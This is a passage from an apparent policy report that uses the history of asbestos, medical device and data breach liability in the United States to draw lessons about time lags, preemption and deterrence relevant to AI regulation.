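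RAND estimated that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Defence costs took 31 cents of each dollar and the claimants' own lawyers and expenses took 27 cents, which left 42 cents for the claimants. They received about $30 billion, an average of about $41,000 each, but the amounts varied widely by disease. People with mesothelioma made up 3% or 4% of recent claimants and received roughly a fifth of the compensation, or more on some estimates.

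In 1982, respected analysts thought that future asbestos costs could reach $38 billion, which was far too low. The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) cited estimates of $200 billion to $265 billion for the eventual total. New claims for the milder conditions had begun to fall by then, so $265 billion may prove too high.

### Bankruptcy and the failure of class settlements

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its current debts, and the bankruptcy judge attributed the filing to "the anticipation of massive personal injury liability in the future". Two smaller asbestos companies had already filed, one in 1976.

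The company's reorganisation plan, confirmed in 1988, set up a trust to pay victims and barred them from suing the reorganised company. The trust received assets valued at more than $3 billion, including 80% of the company's shares. This exceeded a year's revenue, so it counts as a material payout. The planners expected 50,000 to 100,000 future claims. Within two years the trust was so short of money that a judge stopped most payments. When payments resumed in 1995, the trust paid 10% of each claim's agreed value. In 2001, with consultants predicting another 1.5 million claims, it cut the rate to 5%.

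Other defendants hoped to cap their liability without going bankrupt. In the early 1990s about twenty of them negotiated with leading plaintiffs' lawyers to settle existing claims and, through a class action, all future ones. The Supreme Court rejected the class settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). The same representatives had bargained for people who were already ill and people who had only been exposed, although their interests conflicted. Those who were ill wanted large payments immediately, while those who were still healthy needed the fund to last for decades. Many of the healthy members might not have known that they had been exposed, so they could hardly decide whether to leave the class.

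In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to accept a settlement's terms as proof that Fibreboard had too little money to pay every asbestos claimant. Claimants could not opt out of the settlement, and its supporters argued that a court had to divide what money there was. But the lawyers and companies had set the size of the fund by agreement, and Fibreboard would have kept nearly all of its net worth.

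After these decisions, bankruptcy was the main way left to deal with future claims together. Congress had amended the bankruptcy code in 1994 to authorise trusts like Johns-Manville's. A court appoints someone to represent future victims, and 75% of the current claimants who vote must support the plan. RAND counted at least 73 asbestos-related bankruptcies by mid-2004, about half of them since the start of 2000. Each bankruptcy made others more likely, because when a leading defendant stopped paying, lawyers sought more from the rest and looked for new defendants, including companies that had never made asbestos products. RAND points out that this weakens deterrence, because a company has little reason to be careful if what it pays depends little on what it did.

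Some companies tried to move their assets out of victims' reach. In 1986 Raymark, which had made asbestos products, created a subsidiary called Raytech. Raytech ended up with Raymark's two remaining profitable divisions and none of its asbestos liabilities. Courts held Raytech liable for Raymark's debts to victims anyway, but the litigation over this lasted until 1998.

### Federal bans

The Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, to take effect in stages. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided *Borel*, overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown, as the law required, that less burdensome rules would be inadequate. The ban on new uses survived. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos the United States still imported.

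The 2024 rule immediately ended imports of raw asbestos fibre. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Asbestos* that some chlorine plants, the only remaining users, have until 2036 to replace the fibre, and estimates that they used 50 tonnes in 2025. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026) points out that the rule does not cover asbestos already in homes, schools and workplaces.

Both ADAO, which wants a stronger rule, and chemical industry groups challenged the EPA's asbestos ban in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reassessed the rule, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Section 6 Risk Management Rule (RMR) Litigation* (2025). But by oral argument on 1 June 2026, government lawyers were defending the ban. The judges asked the challengers for evidence that the rule had injured them, which they need in order to sue, according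 to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA’s Asbestos Case* (2026). If none of them can supply such evidence, the rule will stand.

### Whether liability reduced asbestos use

American asbestos consumption peaked in 1973, the year of *Borel*, and fell by 69% over the next nine years. The last column of the table, calculated from Virta's annual figures, shows the share of the country's total consumption from 1900 to 2003 that had occurred by the end of each year.

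| Event | Year | Years from 1900 | US consumption that year (tonnes) | Share of 1900–2003 total already used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merewether and Price report; first suits (approximate) | 1930 | 30 | 192,000 | 11% |
| Selikoff's first major study | 1964 | 64 | 738,000 | 61% |
| Threshold ruling (*Borel*) | 1973 | 73 | 803,000 | 81% |
| Johns-Manville bankruptcy | 1982 | 82 | 247,000 | 96% |
| Johns-Manville trust begins paying | 1988 | 88 | 71,000 | 99% |
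| Federal ban | 1989 | 89 | 55,000 | 99% |
| Court overturns most of the ban | 1991 | 91 | 35,000 | 99% |

Publicity about the medical findings did little by itself to reduce asbestos consumption, at least at first. Consumption was 9% higher in 1973 than in 1964. The 1989 ban came too late to explain the later decline, since consumption had already fallen by 93%.

The effect of liability on asbestos use is hard to separate from that of 1970s regulation. Federal workplace limits on asbestos dust took effect early in the decade, and the Environmental Protection Agency banned most spraying of asbestos insulation in 1973 and most asbestos pipe insulation in 1975. From 1973 to 1975, the use of asbestos in insulation fell by about three-quarters, while its use in brakes and clutches fell by only a sixth. The difference may reflect regulation, but it may also reflect liability, because *Borel* concerned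 insulation. Insulation accounted for only about 3% of American asbestos use in 1973, and most of the later decline was in flooring, cement pipe and roofing. Recessions also reduced consumption, which dropped to 552,000 tonnes in 1975 and recovered to 659,000 the next year.

The evidence that liability reduced asbestos use is stronger from the late 1970s. Consumption fell by 37% in 1980, when suits were multiplying, although a slump in construction probably explains part of that. Stronger evidence comes from after 1991, when consumption kept falling, to under 15,000 tonnes by 2000, even though the court had made most asbestos products legal again. Johns-Manville's bankruptcy had given manufacturers good reason not to return to asbestos. Virta names liability, along with public opposition, as a cause of the move to substitutes such as fibreglass and plastic pipe. But consumption also fell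 in Western Europe, where governments adopted bans, so a country could give up asbestos without American-style lawsuits. Liability probably sped up the decline and helped to make it permanent, but regulation may well have started it.

Liability came too late to prevent most of the harm. By the end of 1973 the United States had already used about four-fifths of the asbestos it would use by 2003, and many of the workers who would fall ill had already inhaled the dust. A 1982 study by William Nicholson and colleagues, summarised by RAND, projected about 432,000 cancer deaths between 1965 and 2029 among workers exposed from 1940 to 1979, with only 11% of the deaths before 1975. A rival study, paid for by Johns-Manville, predicted less than a fifth as many cancers for 1985 to 2009. RAND compared Nicholson's mesothelioma projections with estimates from cancer registries for five years between 1977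 and 1997 and found them within about 20%. The comparison did not cover lung cancer, which accounts for more than half of the projected deaths and is much harder to trace to asbestos because so many of the workers smoked.

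## Medical device liability and its partial removal

Complex implants such as pacemakers came into wide use in the 1960s and 1970s. By then, American courts had largely abandoned the privity rule, and many had adopted strict liability, so injured patients could sue manufacturers without waiting for the law to change. Congress and the Supreme Court later took away most of that right for the riskiest devices.

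### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield was a plastic contraceptive that doctors placed in the uterus. Its inventors sold the rights to A.H. Robins in 1970 for $750,000 and a share of future sales, according to Time's *Robins Runs for Shelter*. The natural deployment date is 1971, when Robins put it on the market, because about 2.2 million women were using it within a few years. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that thousands complained of severe pelvic infections and miscarriages, and that at least 18 women died. Researchers concluded that the shield's string carried bacteria into the uterus. Robins stopped selling the device in 1974 but never acknowledged that it had caused the problems.

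Bradley Post, a Kansas lawyer, won the first jury verdict against Robins in about 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dalkon Shield Company Files for Bankruptcy*. This was only four years after the launch, but Robins had already withdrawn the device. It may have feared lawsuits, but no verdict had forced it to withdraw the device.

The large sums came a decade later. In the first half of 1985, Robins charged $46.2 million to its reserve for Dalkon Shield claims, according to the Pink Sheet's *Robins' Dalkon Shield*. That was about 7% of its 1984 sales of $632 million, though it covered many separate claims. By August 1985 Robins faced more than 12,000 suits, and it filed for bankruptcy that month while its other products were still selling well, much as Johns-Manville had done three years earlier.

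The bankruptcy judge then had to estimate the total value of the remaining claims. The parties' experts gave him estimates from $1.2 billion to $7.2 billion, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Estimation Hearing and Disclosure Statement*. In December 1987 he chose $2.475 billion, which was almost four times Robins's 1984 sales and clearly a material payout. Another drug company, American Home Products, bought Robins, and the trust began to pay. By the time it closed in 2000, the trust had paid almost $3 billion to more than 218,000 people, according to the library's *Guide to the Dalkon Shield Claimants Trust Collection*. The average was a little under $14,000 each.

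### Approval before sale

Under a 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against a dangerous device only once it was on the market. After reports of harm from the Dalkon Shield, several pacemakers and some artificial eye lenses, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026), the riskiest devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must submit clinical studies and other evidence that the device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety.

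Most other devices that need review go through a shorter process called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before sale and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new infusion pump, for example, can qualify if it does the same job as an older pump in the same way.

The 1976 law also barred states from imposing any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause plainly applied to the device rules that at least 13 states had at the time, but it was much less clear whether it also applied to lawsuits. If an Ohio jury decides that a pacemaker's wire should have been thicker, the manufacturer must thicken the wire or keep paying damages, much as if Ohio had regulated the wire. But the clause did not mention lawsuits, and Congress had passed the law to protect patients.

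### *Lohr* and *Riegel*

The Supreme Court first considered this question in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after part of her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as equivalent to an older device, but the Court let her suit proceed because clearance establishes only that a device resembles an earlier one. The FDA had not required the pacemaker to have any particular design, so there was no federal design requirement for a jury's view of the design to add to. Federal manufacturing and labelling rules did apply to the pacemaker, but they were too general to displace state law. A different majority of the justices said that the 1976 law would sometimes bar a lawsuit, but did not settle when.

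In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court largely settled whether federal law blocks state injury suits over medical devices with full premarket approval. A catheter with that approval had ruptured in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The Court reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device, because the manufacturer must build it almost exactly as the approved application describes. It also found that the duties state courts enforce in injury suits count as state requirements. A verdict that an approved catheter should have had a different design or label would therefore add to the federal requirements, which federal law forbids.

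Justice Ginsburg dissented from the eight-to-one ruling, arguing that Congress had not meant to cut back patients' lawsuits so drastically. Supporters of the ruling answer that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients against its risks, while a jury sees only the injured patient. That argument is reasonable when the FDA has good evidence, but a trial can uncover dangers that nobody knew of at approval.

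The decision came 32 years after the clause it interpreted. It also covered few products, though they include many of the devices that keep people alive. Fewer than 1% of new devices needed full approval, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*

*Riegel* seems to have reduced litigation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) compared fully approved devices with cleared devices that had generated many injury and malfunction reports. After 2008, the rate of mass litigation over the approved devices fell significantly relative to the cleared ones.

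### The claims that survive

A patient with a fully approved device can still sue if the state duty matches, or "parallels", a federal one. Suppose the FDA approved a heart valve with a two-millimetre weld and the factory made some with one-millimetre welds. A patient injured by a thin weld could sue under state law because federal law already required the thicker one. Several courts have also allowed suits against manufacturers that failed to report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, where state law imposed a similar duty to warn.

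A second ruling, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), limits these claims. Patients with bone screws argued that a consultant had helped to mislead the FDA into clearing the screws. The Supreme Court barred the claim because only the federal government may enforce the FDA's rules. Patients are therefore left with what lower courts call a "narrow gap", in which a claim must exist in its own right under state law but demand no more than federal law does.

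| Product | What the FDA reviews | Can a patient sue over its design or warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Evidence that this device is safe and effective | Usually not, except through a parallel claim |
| Device with 510(k) clearance | Similarity to a device already on sale | Usually yes |
| Brand-name drug | Evidence that this drug is safe and effective | Usually yes over warnings; courts disagree about design |
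| Generic drug | Equivalence to the brand-name drug | Usually not |

The drug rules show that strict federal review does not by itself remove liability. Congress never wrote a preemption clause for prescription drugs, so courts ask whether a company could have obeyed both federal and state law. A brand-name manufacturer may strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA approval, so in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a weak warning. There was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger one. Generic manufacturers must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it on their own, so the Court has barred similar suits against them.

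Lawsuits over pelvic mesh show how much litigation is still possible over cleared devices. Surgeons implant this netting to support weakened organs, and the FDA cleared the first mesh made specifically for pelvic organ prolapse in 2002. Many women later reported pain and other complications. By 2019 lawyers had spent nine years on suits for 104,000 patients and had resolved tens of thousands of them for about $7.25 billion, according to a court order that Neural IT summarises. The first very large settlement came in 2014, when American Medical Systems agreed to pay up to $830 million for 20,000 claims, according to Drugwatch's *Transvaginal Mesh Lawsuit Settlements*. The payout averaged at most $41,500 per claim, but the total was easily material for the company's parent, Endo. The settlement came twelve years after the 2002 clearance, while the judge's order in the Dalkon Shield case came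 sixteen years after that device's launch.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions have mostly strengthened *Riegel*. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most claims by a patient who alleged that fluid had leaked into an approved cochlear implant and caused a short circuit, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025). A district court also held in 2025 that device preemption remains intact after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges need not defer to agencies' readings of statutes, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

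In the most important recent ruling, *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court barred a claim that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a warning that the Environmental Protection Agency had not required. The pesticide statute has a preemption clause very similar to the one for devices, and seven justices relied on *Riegel*, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision*. The Court also rejected the argument that evidence discovered after approval allows such claims to proceed. The wording of a preemption clause can therefore affect products far beyond the one it was written for, which is relevant to any proposal for Congress to displace state AI laws.

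In *Recent FDA Development Warrants Revisiting Tampon Preemption*, Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, suggests using *Durnell* to challenge *Lohr* directly. If that succeeded, the far larger group of cleared devices could gain protection too. The firm also disputes the basis for parallel claims. The Congressional Research Service reads *Riegel* as accepting them in principle, but Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* points to a remark in *Durnell* that *Riegel* never considered them.

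For medical software, as for other devices, the protection depends on the route to market. If the FDA cleared a program as equivalent to an older one, *Lohr* applies and the manufacturer can still be sued. The law is less settled for devices of low or moderate risk that have no older equivalent. The FDA can admit these through De Novo classification and attach special controls, such as particular tests. The defence lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law has argued that preemption should have ended a suit over one such device. If courts accept that special controls count as device-specific requirements, much new medical software could gain some protection.

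### Breast implants and the risk of error

Doctors had evidence that asbestos was harmful decades before courts made manufacturers pay, but makers of silicone breast implants agreed to pay before there was comparable evidence against their product. Women with implants reported joint pain and other symptoms and blamed leaking silicone. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to a class settlement of more than $4 billion, which failed when far more women registered than expected. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995 and agreed to a $3.2 billion settlement in 1998.

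Congress had meanwhile asked for a scientific review. The resulting Institute of Medicine report, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (Bondurant, Ernster and Herdman, 1999), found that women with implants were no more likely than other women to develop cancer or several other major diseases. But it also found that implants often caused painful local complications, some of which needed surgery (CancerNetwork, *IOM Finds No Link Between Silicone Implants and Cancer*).

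Lawyers and advocates for the women objected that the report only reviewed existing studies and that manufacturers had paid for some of them. A later government study supports its conclusion about joint and immune disorders. Many women with implants told the National Cancer Institute that they had such disorders, but when two specialists examined their medical records, they judged few of the cases likely. The results appeared in 2004. (In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, but the suits of the 1990s were not about that disease.)

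The manufacturers probably paid a great deal for illnesses their products had not caused, although women with ruptured or painful implants had real injuries. Fast liability risks this error when a product is new and the symptoms are common, because some users will fall ill by chance and juries may have to decide before good studies exist.

### How suits over jaw implants reached other devices

Lawsuits can also deprive patients of useful products, and the best evidence comes from jaw joint implants. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, began selling an implant in the 1980s that oral surgeons liked. Several years later, the surgeons found that it was breaking apart and damaging bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants.

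Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from it was a few thousand dollars. Patients and their spouses filed 651 suits. DuPont won every one that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. In January 1993 the company told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants of any kind. Other large suppliers withdrew too, and in one industry survey about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant manufacturers.

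Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used these events to estimate how liability affects new inventions. They divided medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories and compared those in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated. If implant categories had kept pace with the others, they would have averaged 1.54 patents a year after 1990. They averaged 0.56 fewer, a shortfall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

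The loss of suppliers seems to explain most of the decline in implant patenting, rather than patients becoming wary of implants or manufacturers fearing suits against themselves. Foreign companies faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad. Their implant patenting fell by only 0.11 patents per category per year relative to other devices, compared with 0.45 for American companies. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, but this is a rough figure that does not fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused.

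DuPont's experience also shows that lawsuits can lead a company to change its conduct even if it never loses a case. Existing law protected suppliers of sound raw materials, but they still had to pay to defend themselves hundreds of times. Congress addressed this in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy. The Act lets a supplier ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit early if its material was not defective and it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Suppliers had invoked the Act five times by 2016 and won each time.

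American implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. The Act probably helped, but manufacturers had also found other materials and promised to cover suppliers' legal costs. Patenting did not rise above that level to make up for the missing years, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than postponed them.

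Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI and robotics. A large company that sells a general-purpose input to many industries may refuse to serve the riskiest one if the harms are hard to predict and the customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. Their argument is strongest where that industry brings in little of the supplier's revenue, as implants did for DuPont.

### Suits against the manufacturers themselves

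Other researchers have found that liability does much less harm to innovation, and some have found that it helps. In an earlier study, summarised in a Cato Institute brief, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% in states that capped damages for pain and suffering. Doctors who face larger claims may be more willing to pay for safer equipment, which would give inventors a reason to develop it.

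Their 2024 study followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced mass litigation over one type of device, its chance of applying to sell a new device of that type in a given year fell from 37% to about 22%. The litigation typically lasted about seven years, and applications recovered starting around the second year after it ended. Competitors selling the same type of device cut back about half as much. The defendants did not slow down in neighbouring product lines or file fewer patents, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of the problem reports for devices introduced during or after the litigation. Without sales figures, though, this is only weak evidence that those devices were safer.

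The study also found that lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file some problem reports in an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Companies with more published reports were more likely to face mass litigation, but additional unpublished reports made no difference.

Some of the delay in new products may come from the rules of evidence rather than from engineering time. In some states, plaintiffs can present a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a device during a lawsuit. Galasso and Luo found that new products stayed scarce until the litigation ended, however long it took. Faster trials might therefore bring safer devices to patients sooner.

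## Data breach liability, unsettled after two decades

When hackers copy a company's customer records, nobody is physically hurt and many customers never lose money. American courts have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether those customers can sue the company. Meanwhile, regulators and legislatures have imposed some of the costs that private suits did not.

### Notification laws

Thieves were stealing personal records from networked computers well before 2003, but a company that discovered a theft usually had no duty to tell anyone. If a thief took out a loan in someone's name, the victim could rarely find out which company's records the thief had used, and so had no one to sue. In July 2003 California became the first state to require companies to notify residents when an outsider had probably acquired their unencrypted personal data.

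This makes 2003 a workable starting date, although it marks when breaches became visible rather than when the technology spread. Starting from 1995, when businesses were moving onto the internet, would add eight years to every lag.

The law's effect became clear in 2005, after ChoicePoint, which sold personal records, found that some of its customers were identity thieves posing as businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people the law required it to tell. After a public outcry, it wrote to roughly 110,000 people elsewhere. Other states soon copied California. More than forty had a notification law by the end of 2009, and Alabama became the fiftieth in 2018. Mississippi, by contrast, took fifty years to adopt the rule in *MacPherson*.

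Victims learn from a breach notice which company they can sue and when the breach happened. After the department store Neiman Marcus announced in January 2014 that malware had exposed about 350,000 payment cards, customers filed several class actions.

Legislators also hoped that the embarrassment of sending notices would make companies more careful. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Since breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, this is about 2% of the total. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, had reported the same 2% from an early draft and thought it disappointing. The estimate relies on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and people who receive notices may complain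 more often, which would hide some of the benefit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) described the question as still "far from settled".

### Standing

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy. A stolen wallet is clearly a concrete injury, but it is much less clear whether a stolen card number is one if the thief has not used it.

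The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they suspected the government was intercepting their communications. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" for standing, and that the groups could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not imminent. A footnote added that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. Many federal trial judges then dismissed suits by breach victims who had not yet suffered fraud, according to Mondaq's *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus*.

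One of the dismissed suits was against Neiman Marcus. Thieves had used 9,200 of the 350,000 exposed cards, and the cardholders had got their money back. The federal appeals court in Chicago revived the suit in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group* (2015). Chief Judge Wood reasoned that the holders of those 9,200 cards had lost time sorting out the charges, and that the other customers faced a substantial risk of fraud because hackers steal card numbers to use them. She therefore found that paying for credit monitoring was a reasonable response and a concrete injury. She also noted that Neiman Marcus probably would not have offered customers a year of free monitoring if the risk were negligible.

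*Remijas* came twelve years after California's law and is the best candidate for a threshold ruling. But it decided only that the customers could bring their case, and the defendant, Neiman Marcus, was a store that held data rather than a maker of software. In 2017 Neiman Marcus agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.6 million, which was less than $5 a card and about 0.03% of its annual revenue.

The Supreme Court narrowed standing again in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, warning that their names matched those on a list of potential terrorists and criminals. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to outsiders could recover damages, because their injury resembled defamation, which courts had long recognised. The other 6,332 could not, even though TransUnion had violated a federal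 statute, because no outsider had seen their alerts. The risk that an outsider would see them later did not support a claim for damages.

This weakened the part of *Remijas* that relied on future risk. Federal judges now look for evidence that someone has misused or published the data. After a breach exposed the data of 2.8 million people, a Nebraska judge let only one plaintiff proceed, with one claim (Bloomberg Law, *Sav-Rx Stuck With One Claim in Class Suit Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026). Privacy suits over AI training data face the same test in federal court. State courts set their own standing rules, but defendants can move most large class actions to federal court, at least until a federal judge finds that the plaintiffs lack standing.

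### The economic loss rule

Even a data breach victim who has lost money may be unable to sue for negligence. Under the economic loss rule, a careless person generally does not owe damages for purely financial harm. If a truck driver damages a bridge and the city closes it for a month, the bridge's owner can sue for repairs, but a nearby café cannot sue for lost sales. Without such a limit, one accident could make the driver liable to every business that lost customers. Breach victims usually have only financial losses, so the rule can bar their claims entirely.

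In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court gave data breach victims a way around the economic loss rule. Hackers had taken the names, Social Security numbers and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and criminals had used some of the data to file false tax returns. The trial judge dismissed the employees' suit under that rule. He also feared that hundreds of thousands of similar suits would follow, found no accepted standard of reasonable data security, and noted that the legislature had required companies only to notify victims.

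The state's supreme court reversed. UPMC had required its employees to hand over the data and, they alleged, had stored it without proper encryption or firewalls. If so, UPMC had created the risk that criminals exploited, and the criminals' actions did not excuse it. The court also held that the economic loss rule did not bar the employees from recovering financial losses, because UPMC's duty to take reasonable care existed independently of any contract. If the duty had come only from a contract, the employees would have had to sue under that contract.

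*Dittman* was the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise such a duty, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2019). It came fifteen years after the first notification law, and courts in other states don't have to follow it. Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Panel Affirms Trial Court's Dismissal Of Health Data Breach Case* (2026) reports that an Oregon appeals court has since upheld the dismissal of a negligence suit over stolen health records because the plaintiff had alleged only economic losses.

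### Regulators and large settlements

While private suits were failing, the FTC brought cases under its power to stop "unfair" business practices. Wyndham, a hotel company, disputed that this power covered computer security. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taken data on more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court sided with the agency, which did not have to meet the standing test that customers faced. Wyndham settled that December, agreeing to a security programme and regular audits for twenty years, but it paid nothing. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled out the main method it had used to win refunds for consumers.

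The largest early payout came from the credit bureau Equifax. In 2017 hackers took the records of about 147 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free web program, for which a fix had been available for two months. In July 2019 Equifax agreed with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, most states and the victims' lawyers to pay at least $575 million. The payout was easily material, but it came to under $4 per person. The settlement offered $125 in cash to people who already had credit monitoring. Millions applied, but only $31 million had been set aside for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full.

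Heartland, which processed card payments, made a material payout over a breach before Equifax did. In 2010 it agreed to pay banks that issued Visa cards up to $60 million, more than 3% of its annual revenue. But the card networks' contractual rules bound Heartland and gave the banks a remedy that their customers lacked.

The table compares Equifax with later settlements, using each company's revenue in the year before it settled.

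| Company | Settlement | People affected | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 2019 | 147 million | At least $575 million | 17% |
| Capital One | 2022 | 98 million | $190 million | 0.6% |
| T-Mobile | 2022 | 77 million | $350 million | 0.4% |
| 23andMe | 2024 | 6.4 million | $30 million | 14% |
| AT&T | 2025 | Over 100 million | $177 million | 0.1% |

In the first four settlements, companies paid between about $2 and $5 per person. A payout of that size is a significant expense only for a company that earns little from each person whose data it holds. Equifax's revenue was about $23 per person affected, while T-Mobile's was about $1,000. 23andMe, a genetic testing company whose sales were already falling, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

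### Statutory damages in California

California tried to solve the problem of proving a loss. Since January 2020, residents have been able to sue a business if its unreasonable security allowed someone to steal certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as Social Security numbers. They can claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The law originally set these at $100 to $750 per person for each incident, and the range rose with inflation to $107 to $799 in 2025.

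Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue loses the records of one million Californians in this way. It would owe between the statutory minimum of $107 million and the maximum of $799 million, or about 5% to 40% of its revenue, even if no thief ever used the data. At Equifax's rate of about $3.90 per person, the same breach would cost $3.9 million. At the statutory minimum, a company that estimates a 1% yearly chance of such a breach and a successful suit could justify spending up to $1.07 million a year to eliminate the risk, compared with only $39,000 at Equifax's rate.

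In practice the threat is smaller. Victims must still show that the company's security was unreasonable, and after *TransUnion* those without a concrete injury have to sue in state court. Customers may also have signed contracts that require private arbitration and forbid class actions. Settlements therefore tend to be far below the statutory minimum.

### What breaches cost companies

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, examined more than 230 federal breach suits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when victims had suffered financial harm. If 10% of breaches without financial harm led to suits, for example, about 28% of those with it would. The odds were six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring, but companies that offer it may differ in other ways, so the offer itself may not prevent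 suits. An offer can also help plaintiffs show that the risk is real, as it did in the case against Neiman Marcus. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged financial loss or when a judge had certified a class.

Lawsuits are only one of the costs of a breach, and the total is usually modest. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises Romanosky's study of 12,000 incidents. The typical incident cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year, and most cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. The security writer Schneier concluded in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016) that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. Romanosky was more cautious, suggesting that companies might already be spending the right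 amount. That would be true only if companies bore most of the cost of a breach, and they don't when victims can't recover their losses.

Costs have risen since then. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that the median loss from a security incident grew from 0.08% of the victim company's revenue in 2008 to 0.65% in 2024. It put a typical company's chance of an incident at 9.3% a year, which at the median loss implies an expected annual loss of about 0.06% of revenue. This understates the risk, because the worst 5% of incidents cost more than a year's revenue, though losses that large mainly affect small companies. Among companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, 95% of losses were below about $266 million, which is at most 2.7% of revenue.

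Retailers are an exception to the rising trend. Their median loss fell from $6.5 million to about $142,000 over the same period. The Cyentia Institute tentatively attributes the drop to chip cards and the card industry's security standards. If that is right, private contracts may have done more than shoppers' lawsuits to protect their card numbers.

### Software makers

The suits discussed so far were against companies that held data. The makers of the software that hackers exploit have paid very little, even though they are often better able to remove the flaw. If 2,000 companies use the same defective program, its maker can fix the code once, while each customer can only wait for the fix and install it, and may be hacked first.

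Licences protect software makers from claims by their own customers. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor had used a faulty program to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. Washington's supreme court enforced a licence term that limited the contractor's damages to the price of the program. People whose data is stolen never agreed to the licence, but the economic loss rule may block their claims. The software maker can also blame the hackers, or the customer that was slow to install a fix. Strict product liability offers little help because it mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and courts have often doubted that software is a product.

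This near-immunity helps explain why breach liability has had so little effect on insecure code. The Cyentia Institute found that attacks through internet-facing applications rose from under 10% of incidents with a known method of entry to as much as 38%. Companies write some of these applications and buy others. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software makers liable for careless security. Congress has not passed such a law, though the European Union has extended its product liability law to software.

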